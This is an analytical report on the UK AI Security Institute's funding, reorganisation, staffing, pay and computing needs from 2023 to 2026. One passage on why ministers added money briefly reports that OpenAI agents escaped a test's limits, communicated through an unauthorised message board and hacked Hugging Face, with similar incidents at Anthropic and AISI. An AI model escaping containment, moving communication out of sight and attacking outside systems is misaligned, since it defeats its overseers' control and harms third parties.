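The June 2025 spending review was "zero-based", so departments had to justify all their spending, not just changes to the previous year's budget. HM Treasury called it the first such review in nearly 18 years. Departments also had to cut their running costs. DSIT planned to save £32 million a year by 2028/29, or 5.6 per cent of its 2025/26 day-to-day budget, excluding depreciation and overseas aid. About two-thirds was to come from what the National Audit Office lists as "organisational effectiveness", which includes cutting posts and changing the mix of staff grades. Another £7 million was to come from AI and automation.

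Most of AISI's money was outside this exercise because DSIT measured the savings against its resource budget and treats AISI's allocation, which is research money, as capital. Any policy or operations staff paid from the resource budget would have been exposed to the savings.

But AISI lost more through its research allocation than it would have lost to the efficiency drive. Its budget fell by 9 per cent in April 2026, when DSIT's efficiency target for the year was 1.6 per cent. The cut came to £6 million, in a year when the whole department planned net savings of £9 million. The two sums come from different budgets, and DSIT did not describe AISI's cut as an efficiency saving, but the pressure on public spending still seems to have affected the institute.

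### AISI beside other research programmes

DSIT's October 2025 research plans show how AISI's budget compares with the department's other research spending. The figures below are in millions of pounds, and the percentages are in cash terms.

| Programme | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2029/30 | Change from 2025/26 | Change from 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI | 8,811 | 9,220 | 9,986 | +13.3% | +8.3% |
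| EU programmes | 2,736 | 2,121 | 2,200 | −19.6% | +3.7% |
| UK Space Agency | 668 | 679 | 720 | +7.8% | +6.0% |
| Met Office | 310 | 327 | 347 | +11.9% | +6.1% |
| ARIA | 184 | 220 | 400 | +117.4% | +81.8% |
| National Academies | 217 | 219 | 235 | +8.3% | +7.3% |
| Office for Life Sciences | 129 | 264 | 146 | +13.2% | −44.7% |
| National Measurement System | 130 | 131 | 145 | +11.5% | +10.7% |
| AISI | 66 | 60 | 60 | −9.1% | 0.0% |

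AISI is the only organisation in the table with less cash in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The only other line that falls is Britain's payment towards EU programmes, which DSIT attributed to the winding down of a temporary guarantee scheme and to a correction mechanism in the agreement with the EU. With inflation at 2 per cent a year, AISI's buying power falls by 16 per cent, while that of the Space Agency and the National Academies stays roughly the same, UKRI's rises by about 5 per cent and ARIA's doubles.

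According to DSIT's footnotes, several of these series have breaks. UKRI's growth is probably overstated, because its 2025/26 figure leaves out a few programmes that DSIT managed itself, while the later figures include work that UKRI will do on DSIT's behalf. UKRI spent £10.02 billion in 2024/25, slightly more than its plan for 2029/30. This suggests that 2025/26 was a low starting point, although the spending figure may cover money that the plan leaves out.

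The Space Agency became part of DSIT in April 2026, so its later figures may not cover exactly the same costs as its earlier ones. The sums for EU programmes after 2027 are provisional because Britain has not yet negotiated its place in the successor programmes. The Office for Life Sciences' budget peaks temporarily while Our Future Health, a large medical research study, finishes recruiting volunteers. The Met Office's supercomputer payment falls between the years shown.

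A comparison starting from 2026/27 avoids the break in UKRI's figures and the fall in EU payments. AISI still does badly on it, with a flat budget while every other budget line except life sciences grows. DSIT's footnote for AISI mentions no change in what the figures cover, so the institute's 9 per cent cut seems to be real.

ARIA is the most useful comparison because it is also small, new and devoted to risky technical work. DSIT planned to raise ARIA's annual budget by £216 million over four years, an increase of more than three times AISI's entire budget. Ministers in 2025 were therefore willing to expand a young research body, but they chose ARIA rather than AISI.

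### The abolition of DSIT

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in his first week as prime minister. He also scrapped the government's digital identity scheme, which his predecessor, Keir Starmer, had already made voluntary (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). The new government was therefore prepared to drop technology programmes as well as reorganise them.

AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, and ministers announced no change to its £60 million for 2026/27. In the House of Lords, the minister Ruth Anderson confirmed that UKRI would keep its £9.22 billion, the figure in DSIT's plan for the year. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reported no promise from her about AISI's budget. According to the article, when Lord Tarassenko asked for reassurance that AISI would keep its momentum, she pointed to the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan,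 who would attend cabinet, and to AISI's new home at the centre of government.

Tarassenko was more worried about time than money. He expected any new department to need 12 months to settle, a period he equated with three generations of advanced AI models. A reorganisation can waste part of a budget without reducing it, because staff are still paid while they wait for decisions on contracts or recruitment. No figures show whether this happened at AISI. The institute also had to stop some of its testing that summer after a security incident there.

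The move also changed which programmes AISI competes with for money. In DSIT it belonged to a research budget of £58.5 billion over four years, and its extra £3.0 million in February 2026 may have come from spare money there. UKRI has moved to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the Cabinet Office has no research portfolio of comparable size. AISI is therefore less likely to receive spare research money late in the year, but also less likely to lose money to a larger science programme in trouble.

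Ministers brought AISI into the Cabinet Office while moving other teams out, including the equality office and the unit that fights fraud against the public sector. *Machinery of Government changes* describes the departures as a way to "slim down the centre of government". Bringing AISI in at the same time suggests that ministers thought its work belonged near the prime minister. The move also puts the institute in a department that ministers want to keep small.

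### The October 2026 Budget

The Budget of 28 October 2026 should have been the hardest of these tests. Conflict in the Middle East had pushed up government borrowing costs, and the Office for Budget Responsibility expected debt interest to average £14 billion a year more than it had forecast in the spring. The chancellor presented the Budget as built on fiscal discipline (Healey, 2026, *Budget 2026 speech*).

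The Treasury absorbed much of the shock instead of passing it on to departments. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) ruled out broad tax rises and used some of the government's "headroom", the margin by which it expects to meet its own borrowing rules. The margin against the stricter rule fell to £15 billion in 2029/30. AISI's success is less remarkable than the interest bill alone would suggest, because the chancellor chose to use headroom before looking for deep savings. He also found £2.6 billion for a one-off payment towards household energy bills, more than 20 times AISI's new money.

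HM Treasury had announced the additional £120 million four days earlier. It said the money was meant to keep Britain at the forefront of understanding AI's capabilities and risks through testing and research. The Treasury also expected AISI to develop technical standards for reducing those risks. These aims are more ambitious than the "current operations" for which DSIT had budgeted a year before.

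The money was part of a package worth around £600 million, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The items with a published cost total £621 million.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
| AISI | £120 million |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |
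| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies | £60 million |
| AI research and procurement contracts | £60 million |
| Local AI work by regional mayors | £30 million |
| Research on AI's economic effects | £23 million |
| Chip design academy | £18 million |
| Prize for AI solutions to public policy problems | £15 million |
| Total | £621 million |

AISI receives 19 per cent of this total. The biosecurity initiative is larger, but its funding is split between a new laboratory (£100 million) and disease surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65 million), so AISI's £120 million is the largest sum for any one organisation. Two-thirds of the package is for security. On Budget day, Koopman's report for City AM, *Budget 2026* (2026), put the total at more than £700 million, including £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems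 that act outside their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in public services.

Some of the money in the package may not have been new. In September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the government had committed £115 million from its Defence Investment Plan to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to respond to incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks largely by themselves). These closely resemble the biosecurity initiative and security unit announced in October, so ministers may have counted some of the money twice. This doubt does not apply to AISI's £120 million, because Narayan's statement included no new money for the institute.

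### When AISI will receive the £120 million

Neither the Treasury's announcement nor Reuters' list gave the years that the £120 million covers. A yearly breakdown would belong in the policy decisions chapter of the Budget report or in the accompanying costings. Any annual figure calculated from the announcement alone would depend on assumptions.

The simplest assumption is that the "additional" £120 million comes on top of the £240 million already planned, and that AISI will receive all of it by March 2030. Its total for the four years from 2026/27 would then be £360 million, 50% more than planned. The annual budget depends on how the Treasury spreads the extra money over those years.

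| Years in which the £120 million arrives | Added each year | AISI's budget in those years | Budget in 2029/30 | 2029/30 in 2025/26 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £30 million | £90 million | £90 million | £83.1 million |
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £40 million | £100 million | £100 million | £92.4 million |
| 2027/28 to 2028/29 | £60 million | £120 million | £60 million | £55.4 million |

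The last column assumes inflation of 2 per cent a year.

The money is unlikely to be spread evenly from 2026/27. AISI would have had only about five months of that year left after the announcement to spend an extra £30 million, equal to half its annual budget.

A period from 2027/28 to 2029/30 is more natural, because it would match the remaining years for which DSIT had planned AISI's budget. At £100 million a year, AISI would have about 40 per cent more buying power in 2029/30 than it had in 2025/26, or 37 per cent more using the higher inflation forecasts of autumn 2026. Its cash budget would also have grown faster than that of any other programme in DSIT's table except ARIA.

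Two published figures weakly suggest a shorter period. The Treasury said its research on how AI will change jobs costs £10 million a year, while Reuters gave £23 million for research on AI's economic effects. If these are the same item, the money would last a little over two years, for example from early 2027 to March 2029, when the day-to-day budgets from the 2025 spending review end. AISI's money may not follow the same timetable, but if it did, the budget would double to £120 million for two years and then return to £60 million.

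The money could also run beyond 2030, which would make the annual increase smaller than in any of these calculations. It is therefore reasonable to say that AISI's total budget to March 2030 has risen by half, provided that the claim states the assumption that the money will not run past that date. There is much less evidence for a claim about any single year.

### Why ministers spared AISI

Ministers have not explained why AISI survived when other programmes did not, so the reasons have to come from the pattern of decisions.

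National security is the explanation closest to what ministers say themselves. Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025 partly to stress security, and four months later the Treasury named security first among its spending review priorities. AISI also gives Britain something to offer its allies. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) called AISI the anchor of British influence over AI governance. They noted that Anthropic gave no other body outside the United States early access to its Mythos models. They also claimed that an AI assurance industry of more than 12,500 people had grown up around the institute, but gave no evidence that those jobs depend on it.

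Security can explain why ministers kept the institute, but not why they reduced its budget. In the 2025 settlement, the Treasury gave the intelligence agencies an extra £600 million in real terms, while the same review led to a cash cut for AISI. If ministers had regarded AISI as fully a security body, they would probably have treated it more like the agencies.

AISI's small size may also have helped protect its budget. Its £240 million was about 0.4 per cent of DSIT's research budget for the four years. Closing it would have saved little and would also have caused an international embarrassment. A chancellor looking for large savings in 2024 could find much bigger ones in the computing projects. But small programmes are not always safe from cuts. DSIT's efficiency plan includes savings of £1 million and £2 million, and the department took £6 million a year from AISI. Size also cannot explain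 why the Treasury later gave AISI more money.

The way government budgets for research also helps explain why AISI's funding held up. Research counts as capital spending, while the 2025 efficiency drive fell on day-to-day budgets. Treasury rules generally stop departments from spending capital money on day-to-day costs, so cutting AISI would have done little to help DSIT meet its efficiency target. DSIT's research budget was also growing, which made it easier to leave programmes in place. These rules protected research spending as a whole, but not AISI's share of it. Labour cancelled the 2024 computing projects even though they were also capital spending, and DSIT gave AISI the worst settlement of any organisation it listed in the 2025 research budget.

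The fourth possible reason, alarm about AI itself, could only have mattered later. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident in a letter to Narayan and asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later Narayan told Parliament about similar incidents at Anthropic and AISI. He promised that as the country invested in using powerful AI, the government would "invest in parallel" in understanding and controlling it.

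Prime Minister Burnham acknowledged in the Commons that September that AI posed risks to national security, after a senior Anthropic researcher warned that it might wipe out humanity, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. MPs also asked him about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The government pledged the £120 million within weeks. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the pledge to the incidents, which it said had put governments under pressure.

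The timing is good but circumstantial evidence that the incidents helped AISI get more money. Baroness Lloyd mentioned no new money when she answered the question about AISI's resources in March 2026. By October the government had found £120 million, although its fiscal position had worsened. But the government had also changed in July, and Burnham's ministers may have favoured AISI for other reasons. The incidents could also have counted against the institute, since one of them was its own. Narayan said that good existing security practice would almost certainly have prevented all of them, which is as much a reason to improve controls in laboratories as to expand a testing body.

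The institute survived 2024 and 2025 without being a priority, probably mainly because of the research budget and AISI's small size. Security and the events of 2026 better explain the new funding.

### Whether flat funding was a cut in capacity

Before October 2026, AISI faced four years of flat funding while the systems it tests were improving quickly. Even a budget that rose with inflation would have paid for a shrinking share of the testing Britain needed.

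In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of the trend. At that rate the tasks become about five times longer in a year. Longer tasks take more processor time to run, and specialists need more time to design them and check the results. Models with more abilities also need more kinds of test. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the speed of AI relative to governments kept her up at night, though she was talking about institutions in general and did not mention AISI's budget.

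The summer's incidents probably also raised the cost of each test. AISI responded with tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring and stronger isolation of the models under test. These measures require staff and equipment but do not increase the number of tests.

AISI's budget is far smaller than those of the leading AI companies, but it does not need to grow as theirs do, because most of what the companies spend goes on building models and serving customers, which AISI does not do. Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in the last year, according to Reuters. At the exchange rate in the same report, AISI's £66 million was worth about $88 million, less than 1 per cent of that. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon put the leading companies' spending on AI at about £500 billion for the year and Britain's at roughly 0.3 per cent of it.

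Testing might become cheaper, because AISI can use AI systems to write tests and analyse results, and the price of running a model of a given ability tends to fall. AISI can also stay useful by testing a well-chosen sample of risks instead of all of them. Much of its computing comes from public supercomputers outside its own budget.

On balance, critics were right that flat funding would reduce AISI's capacity, because a fixed amount of testing covers a shrinking share of what the newest models can do. The size of the loss is unclear without figures for what AISI's tests cost. AISI was also limited by its dependence on companies for access to their models. If Anthropic did withhold a model, a larger budget would not have secured access to it.

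### What the 2027 spending review will decide

HM Treasury confirmed in the October Budget that the next spending review will take place in 2027. The review will set budgets for the years the 2025 review did not cover, and ministers can also reconsider AISI's £60 million for the earlier years.

The main decision for AISI is whether the £120 million becomes part of its normal budget. If the money arrives over two years, the review will determine whether AISI keeps £120 million a year or drops back to £60 million in April 2029. If it arrives over three years, the choice comes a year later, between £100 million and whatever the Treasury offers from 2030/31. The decision will affect AISI before then, because it can hire permanent researchers with lasting money, but a temporary increase would be better spent on contracts, equipment and grants.

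AISI will make its case for funding from inside the Cabinet Office, which does not have a large research budget. It will do so alongside the AI Biosecurity Lab and the National Agentic Security Unit, which did not exist when DSIT drew up its plans in 2025. Both can cite the same fears about AI when they ask the Treasury for money.

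## How the staff grew, and what limits hiring

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants, one of whom was a researcher in frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the day). Three years later AISI had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. Staff figures for the period in between were published at irregular intervals and count different groups.

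| Date | Headcount | Who it counts | Secondees and contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Frontier AI researchers employed by DSIT | Excluded |
| September 2023 | None (50 years of combined experience) | AI researchers | Unclear |
| Autumn 2023 | 14 | Researchers in the Taskforce | Unclear |
| October 2023 | None (150 years of combined experience) | Research team | Unclear |
| February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers | Unclear |
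| May 2024 | Over 30 | Technical researchers | Unclear |
| November 2024 | None | | |
| December 2025 | None | | |
| 2025/26 accounts | Over 100 | All technical staff | Unclear |
| June 2026 | About 200 | Everyone | Unclear |
| Autumn 2026 | Over 100 | All technical staff | Unclear |

The last column matters because AISI has since its first months used secondees, who are on loan from another employer. Some of its senior researchers also work part-time and keep a university post. All the numbers are headcounts, so the full-time equivalent is probably lower.

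### What the counts show

In 2023 Hogarth measured the team by its combined years of experience. In June its only researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three. By September the Frontier AI Taskforce had recruited people with more than 50 years between them, from employers such as DeepMind, Microsoft and the non-profit Redwood Research. Seven weeks later it put the total at 150 years and announced that it had tripled the capacity of its research team. This measure makes early growth look dramatic because it starts from three years and because one veteran adds as much as several newcomers.

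*AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), published in February 2024, was the first progress report to give a headcount. It listed 23 technical researchers with a combined 168 years of experience, or about 7.3 years each. If earlier recruits had the same average experience, the team had about 7 researchers in September 2023 and about 20 at the end of October. An undated written answer from a minister, on Parallel Parliament, gives 14. It must come from that autumn because it uses the name Frontier AI Taskforce and 14 falls between the two estimates.

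In February 2024, Hogarth's target was a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) counted over 30 researchers in May, a gain of about two a month. To reach 50 by December, AISI then needed to add nearly three a month, and it is unclear whether it did. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, a review of the institute's work published that November, gave no staff figure. Beaumont's *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) also gave none and reported only that the team had grown.

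The next firm figure is in the 2025/26 accounts, where DSIT's permanent secretary, Emran Mian, wrote that AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff. If it passed 100 around March 2026, it had added about 70 people net in 22 months, or roughly three a month. That is close to its pace in the first year, when it grew from one researcher to just over 30 in 11 months, so hiring seems to have stayed steady as the institute became better known. The estimate is rough because "over 30" and "over 100" are minimum figures, and AISI may have passed 100 well before March. The label also changed from "technical researchers" to "technical staff", so the later figure may include engineers whom the earlier counts left out.

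The only figure for the whole workforce comes from the AI Security Institute's June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*, which describes an organisation of about 200 people in research, engineering, policy, operations, delivery and national security. About half of AISI's staff are therefore not technical. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" over two years, which is consistent with 200, though "hundreds" slightly overstates it.

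An older figure of 200 is easy to confuse with this one. In February 2024 the minister Saqib Bhatti told an MP that "roughly 200 officials" worked in the AI Policy Directorate and the AI Safety Institute together (written answer, *Artificial Intelligence: Risk Assessment*). That total included teams working on regulation, strategy and international engagement. AISI itself had 23 technical researchers at the time, and treating the 200 as its headcount would wrongly suggest that it had not grown since.

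By autumn 2026, the AI Security Institute's *About* page named a new director but still listed "100+" technical staff. The actual number may have risen since the accounts, or new hires may only have replaced people who left.

### What AISI pays

AISI pays its technical staff a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, the allowance is ordinary pay and arrives with the salary. It lets the institute offer more than a civil service grade would normally permit. But the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base salary. On total pay of £100,000, the employer would contribute £28,970 a year if it were all base salary, but £14,485 if half were allowance.

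Recent adverts show how much more the government will pay for scientific expertise than for other skills.

| Post | Advertised salary | Employer's pension contribution at the lowest salary |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Research Officer | £230,000 to £240,000 | £66,631 |
| Director | £100,000 to £162,500 | £28,970 |
| Strategy lead | £54,415 | £15,764 |

The Director and the Chief Research Officer are equal in rank and lead the institute together. The Director runs policy, national security work and operations, and the Chief Research Officer runs the science. Yet the lowest salary in the institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert is £67,500 more than the most a Director can earn. According to the pension figures, the Chief Research Officer's whole salary counts as base pay, unlike that of ordinary technical staff. The third salary comes from the institute's *Strategy Lead* advert, for a post that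 requires a deep understanding of Whitehall but no technical training.

AISI does not match what AI companies pay. In October 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce reported that pay for machine learning researchers had "ballooned" and that persuading leading researchers to join the government had been its hardest task. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote. The gap is hard to measure precisely because companies often pay partly in shares, whose value changes. The best guide to the most the government will pay is the package AISI is offering for a single post, its research chief, which is worth nearly £297,000 including pension.

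Hogarth said the companies attract people with their prestige and the chance to learn there, as well as with pay. AISI offers a few things that no single company can, such as early access to models from several competing developers and a direct route to ministers. These have been enough to attract some well-paid people. The Star described the institute in May 2026 as staffed by alumni of OpenAI and Google. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind to join AISI and became its chief scientist, had expected to give up most technical safety research when he moved. In *Reflections on AISI*, he called this "a bad take" because he found far more room for independent research than he had assumed.

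### Exceptions, short contracts and secondments

British law requires the civil service to recruit on merit after a fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 allows the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, to exempt particular appointments if the needs of the civil service justify it or the appointment is part of a government employment scheme. The Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field in which the civil service "simply struggles to recruit".

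AISI approached the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, in 2024. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI wanted people who, in their own industry, could expect to start work about a week after applying. DSIT argued that the team had to be set up quickly to meet an urgent goal and that the skills it needed did not exist elsewhere in government.

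The Commission responded by piloting "Class Approvals". It set conditions for a type of role and for how AISI would assess candidates, and AISI could then appoint a small number of people under those conditions without open competition. Candidates still had several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported regularly on its use of the approvals, and once the Commission was satisfied, it expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make. The Commission also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts, from roughly director level upwards.

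The Civil Service Commission considers the pilot a success and has extended the method to other organisations. Its article omits how many people AISI hired this way and how much time it saved, and both the Commission and AISI had reason to present the arrangement well, but the extension is still a fair sign that it worked. Irving, who had less reason to flatter the system once he was leaving, also found that friction with government had in many ways eased over time.

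These exceptions are temporary. Stuart (2024), the First Civil Service Commissioner, told heads of department in a letter that an initial approval could last at most two years. A researcher who joined on such terms in mid-2024 would have needed an extension or a new appointment by mid-2026. If all 100 technical staff were on two-year terms and nobody renewed, AISI would have to hire 50 people a year to stay the same size. The number it actually has to replace must be much lower, since exceptions cover only some of its staff, but short terms still add to its hiring. Short terms would, however, suit the additional £120 million if that money lasts only two or three years.

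AISI has also taken on people who kept jobs elsewhere. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who founded the Collective Intelligence Project, came on secondment in 2023 to help design tests of AI's social effects. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. In 2024 AISI agreed with its Canadian counterpart on ways to exchange staff. Secondments can start quickly and suit people who don't want to leave their employer for good, but AISI loses their experience when the secondment ends.

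AISI can hire researchers of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but its policy and operations staff must meet the usual civil service rules, which favour British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and Europeans with settled status. When recruiting its research chief, AISI warned that the appointment route for other nationalities could delay the successful candidate's start. Security vetting is a stricter barrier than nationality. The two lower levels of clearance that AISI lists usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who has just moved to Britain can therefore take a post that needs no clearance, but may have to wait years to do the most sensitive work.

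In May 2024, AISI planned to open an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit people who would not move to London. Its careers page now lists only offices in Britain.

### Who has left

There is no published turnover rate for AISI. Departures among its leaders and founding staff are better documented.

| Person | Role | Left | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Helped to set up the research programme | By February 2024 | Returned to academia |
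| Rumman Chowdhury | Research director | By February 2024 | Her other projects in the field |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | First researcher | August 2024 | Left the civil service |
| Oliver Ilott | Director | 2025 | Promotion within DSIT |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | By 2026 | Unclear |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | 2026 | Founding a non-profit in California |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | August 2026 | Returned to GCHQ |
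| Brigit Goebelbecker | Strategy principal | 2026 | Head of the Cooperative AI Foundation |

Chowdhury stayed the shortest time. The Taskforce announced her arrival at the end of October 2023, and by early February she and Hogarth had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating". UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported the departure of Rajkumar, who had been there longest.

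Some of these moves benefited the government as a whole. Ilott became interim director general for AI, the DSIT post above AISI (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*), and in June 2026 he was helping to recruit AISI's next leaders. Jade Leung, who does not appear in the table, advised the prime minister on AI while chief technology officer of AISI and has since become its vice-chair.

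Even so, only one of AISI's three research directors from February 2024 still holds the post. Gal and Irving have left it, and Chris Summerfield now shares it with Pawan Mudigonda, a former Google DeepMind scientist. AISI's director has also changed twice. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken over from Beaumont.

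None of the people in the table whose next step is known went to a large AI company. Irving left for family reasons, and several others had taken short-term roles from the start. This suggests that low pay deters people from joining AISI more than it causes them to leave, at least among senior staff. It is weak evidence about ordinary researchers, whose departures are rarely reported and who may find a company's offer harder to refuse.

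### An estimate of the pay bill

AISI's pay bill is not public, but a rough estimate is possible from its headcount and the terms in its adverts. It rests on these assumptions:

- AISI has exactly 100 technical staff, all full-time and on its own payroll.
- Their average pay, including the allowance, is between £80,000 and £140,000. The lower figure is well above the strategy lead's salary and the upper one well below the research chief's.
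- Half of that pay is base salary, on which AISI contributes 28.97 per cent to a pension.
- AISI pays employer's National Insurance, a payroll tax, at 15 per cent of everything above £5,000 a year.

The range for average pay is the least certain of these. The calculation leaves out equipment, training and the cost of recruitment itself.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay | £80,000 | £110,000 | £140,000 |
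| Pension contribution | £11,588 | £15,934 | £20,279 |
| National Insurance | £11,250 | £15,750 | £20,250 |
| Cost per person | £102,838 | £141,684 | £180,529 |
| Cost of 100 people | £10.3 million | £14.2 million | £18.1 million |
| Share of £66 million | 15.6% | 21.5% | 27.4% |
| Left for everything else | £55.7 million | £51.8 million | £47.9 million |

On the middle assumption, technical pay comes to just over a fifth of the £66 million that AISI received at the start of 2025/26. The split between base salary and allowance makes little difference, because the middle estimate would rise by only £1.6 million if all the pay counted towards pensions. Headcount matters more, and 120 technical staff would cost £17 million.

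The other half of the workforce costs less to employ. If AISI has 100 non-technical staff and pays them an average of £54,415, the strategy lead's salary, they cost about £7.8 million with pensions and National Insurance. The whole pay bill would then be about £22 million, or a third of the £66 million budget, leaving £44 million for computing, contractors, grants and other costs. More would be left if some of these staff are paid from a different DSIT budget, which is possible.

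The adverts also give an upper limit on the pay bill without a guess at the average salary. If AISI paid each of its 100 technical staff £230,000, the lowest salary advertised for its research chief, the bill would be £33 million, leaving half the budget.

AISI's own employees therefore probably account for about a third of its budget, so Camrose's remark that the money was spent mainly on people can be true only if those people include outside experts.

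### Whether hiring or money is the limit

In September 2026 a recruiter for AISI claimed that the institute's bottleneck was hiring, not money. Recruiters know how hard it is to find candidates, but they don't usually see the whole budget, and saying an employer has plenty of money helps attract applicants. The claim can be tested against AISI's vacancies, speed of hiring and what its budget could pay for.

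The AI Security Institute's vacancies give little support to the idea that a shortage of suitable candidates limits its hiring. On 12 October 2026 its job board had eight listings, but four were "expressions of interest", which let people put themselves forward for possible future posts. The other four were for an engineering lead, a senior software engineer, a researcher or engineer to test alignment methods, and someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents. Four posts are equivalent to about 4 per cent of the technical staff. If the institute had money for dozens of researchers it could not find, it would probably have advertised more jobs. However, one advert can lead to several appointments, and AISI may prefer to approach the few people it wants directly.

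Tight funding could also explain the short list of vacancies. The list dates from about two weeks before the Budget, when AISI was receiving £60 million a year after a 9 per cent cut.

The evidence on speed supports the recruiter more. AISI's process for technical candidates starts with a CV and a short statement, followed by one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. All this would be very hard to fit into a week, and vetting or a visa can take longer still. How long AISI usually takes is unknown, but the appointment of its Director gives one example. The information pack for candidates is dated 3 June 2026, and de Zoete's appointment was public by 21 August, 11 weeks later. That is quick for a senior public post, though he already knew the institute well because he had helped to set it up.

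The search for a Chief Research Officer began at the same time and offered much more money. AISI's list of leaders, updated since de Zoete arrived, shows no one in that post. A successful candidate may still be working their notice, or the new director may have changed the plan. But in October AISI was also inviting expressions of interest from potential research directors, and Irving, in his farewell post, asked experienced people to "come and do my job". AISI has trouble finding people at this level, even with £230,000 to offer.

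The shortage extends beyond AISI. Wallich, who helped develop AI training for more than 400 civil servants, argues in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that public bodies' AI safety staff and investment are not growing as fast as private AI research. He now manages the relaunch of the Astra Fellowship, a research programme meant partly to ease hiring bottlenecks in the field.

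How much money limits hiring depends on the full cost of a new researcher. Pay and employer's costs come to about £142,000 a year on the middle estimate, but researchers also need computing time, support staff and sometimes outside contractors. Dividing AISI's whole £66 million by 100 technical staff gives £660,000 each, and at that rate £60 million would support only 91 technical staff. So money may well have limited hiring before October 2026, particularly if AISI had already committed much of its budget to contracts and grants.

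If the additional £120 million arrives over three years, AISI will have another £40 million a year. That would pay for about 280 more technical staff if salaries were the only cost, or about 60 if each recruit required as much other spending as current staff do. AISI has been adding about 38 technical staff a year. At that pace, adding 60 would take more than a year and a half, and adding 280 would take more than seven years. The recruiter's claim is therefore probably truer after the Budget than it was in September, before the extra money was announced.

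AISI could also use money to attract staff by raising their pay. Raising the pay of all 100 technical staff by £50,000 through the allowance would cost about £5.8 million a year including National Insurance, slightly less than the £6 million by which AISI's annual budget fell in April 2026. Its pay might still be lower than the companies', and the rise would probably need the Treasury's agreement. But the budget could cover it, so the government's willingness to pay individual researchers more is probably a tighter limit on hiring than the institute's total funding.

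## Access to supercomputers and commercial computing

AISI's pay bill probably takes about a third of its £66 million, and computing takes an unknown part of the rest. AISI does not have to buy all the computing it uses, because AI companies' own machines do much of the processing for its tests and the government has promised it time on public supercomputers.

### Four jobs and the computing they need

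Most AI computing runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. AISI's need for them varies greatly from job to job.

| Job | Where the model runs | What AISI has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a company's closed model | The company's machines | Model calls, plus ordinary servers for the test |
| Running an open-weight model | Machines AISI controls or rents | Enough GPUs to hold the model |
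| Fine-tuning | Usually the same machines | Several times the memory needed to run the model |
| Safety research | Mostly the same machines | Anything from one GPU to thousands |

A company such as OpenAI keeps the weights of a closed model (the numbers learned in training) on its own servers. In each call to the model, AISI sends text over a network connection and receives a reply. The model runs on the company's GPUs, so AISI needs only ordinary computers to send the requests, store the replies and, in a hacking test, simulate the network under attack.

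Testing AI agents takes a great many model calls. An agent works step by step, reading the result of its last command before choosing the next. Each step is a new call that usually repeats much of the earlier record, and a run of several hours can take thousands of calls. AISI also has to repeat each test, because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time, and then test each new model in the same way. Either AISI pays for these calls or the developer donates them, but how they divide the cost is not public.

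Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matter more to AISI as they improve. AISI reports on its home page that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Both models come from Chinese companies, and AISI has good reason not to send sensitive test questions to those companies' servers, so it needs GPUs elsewhere to run the models.

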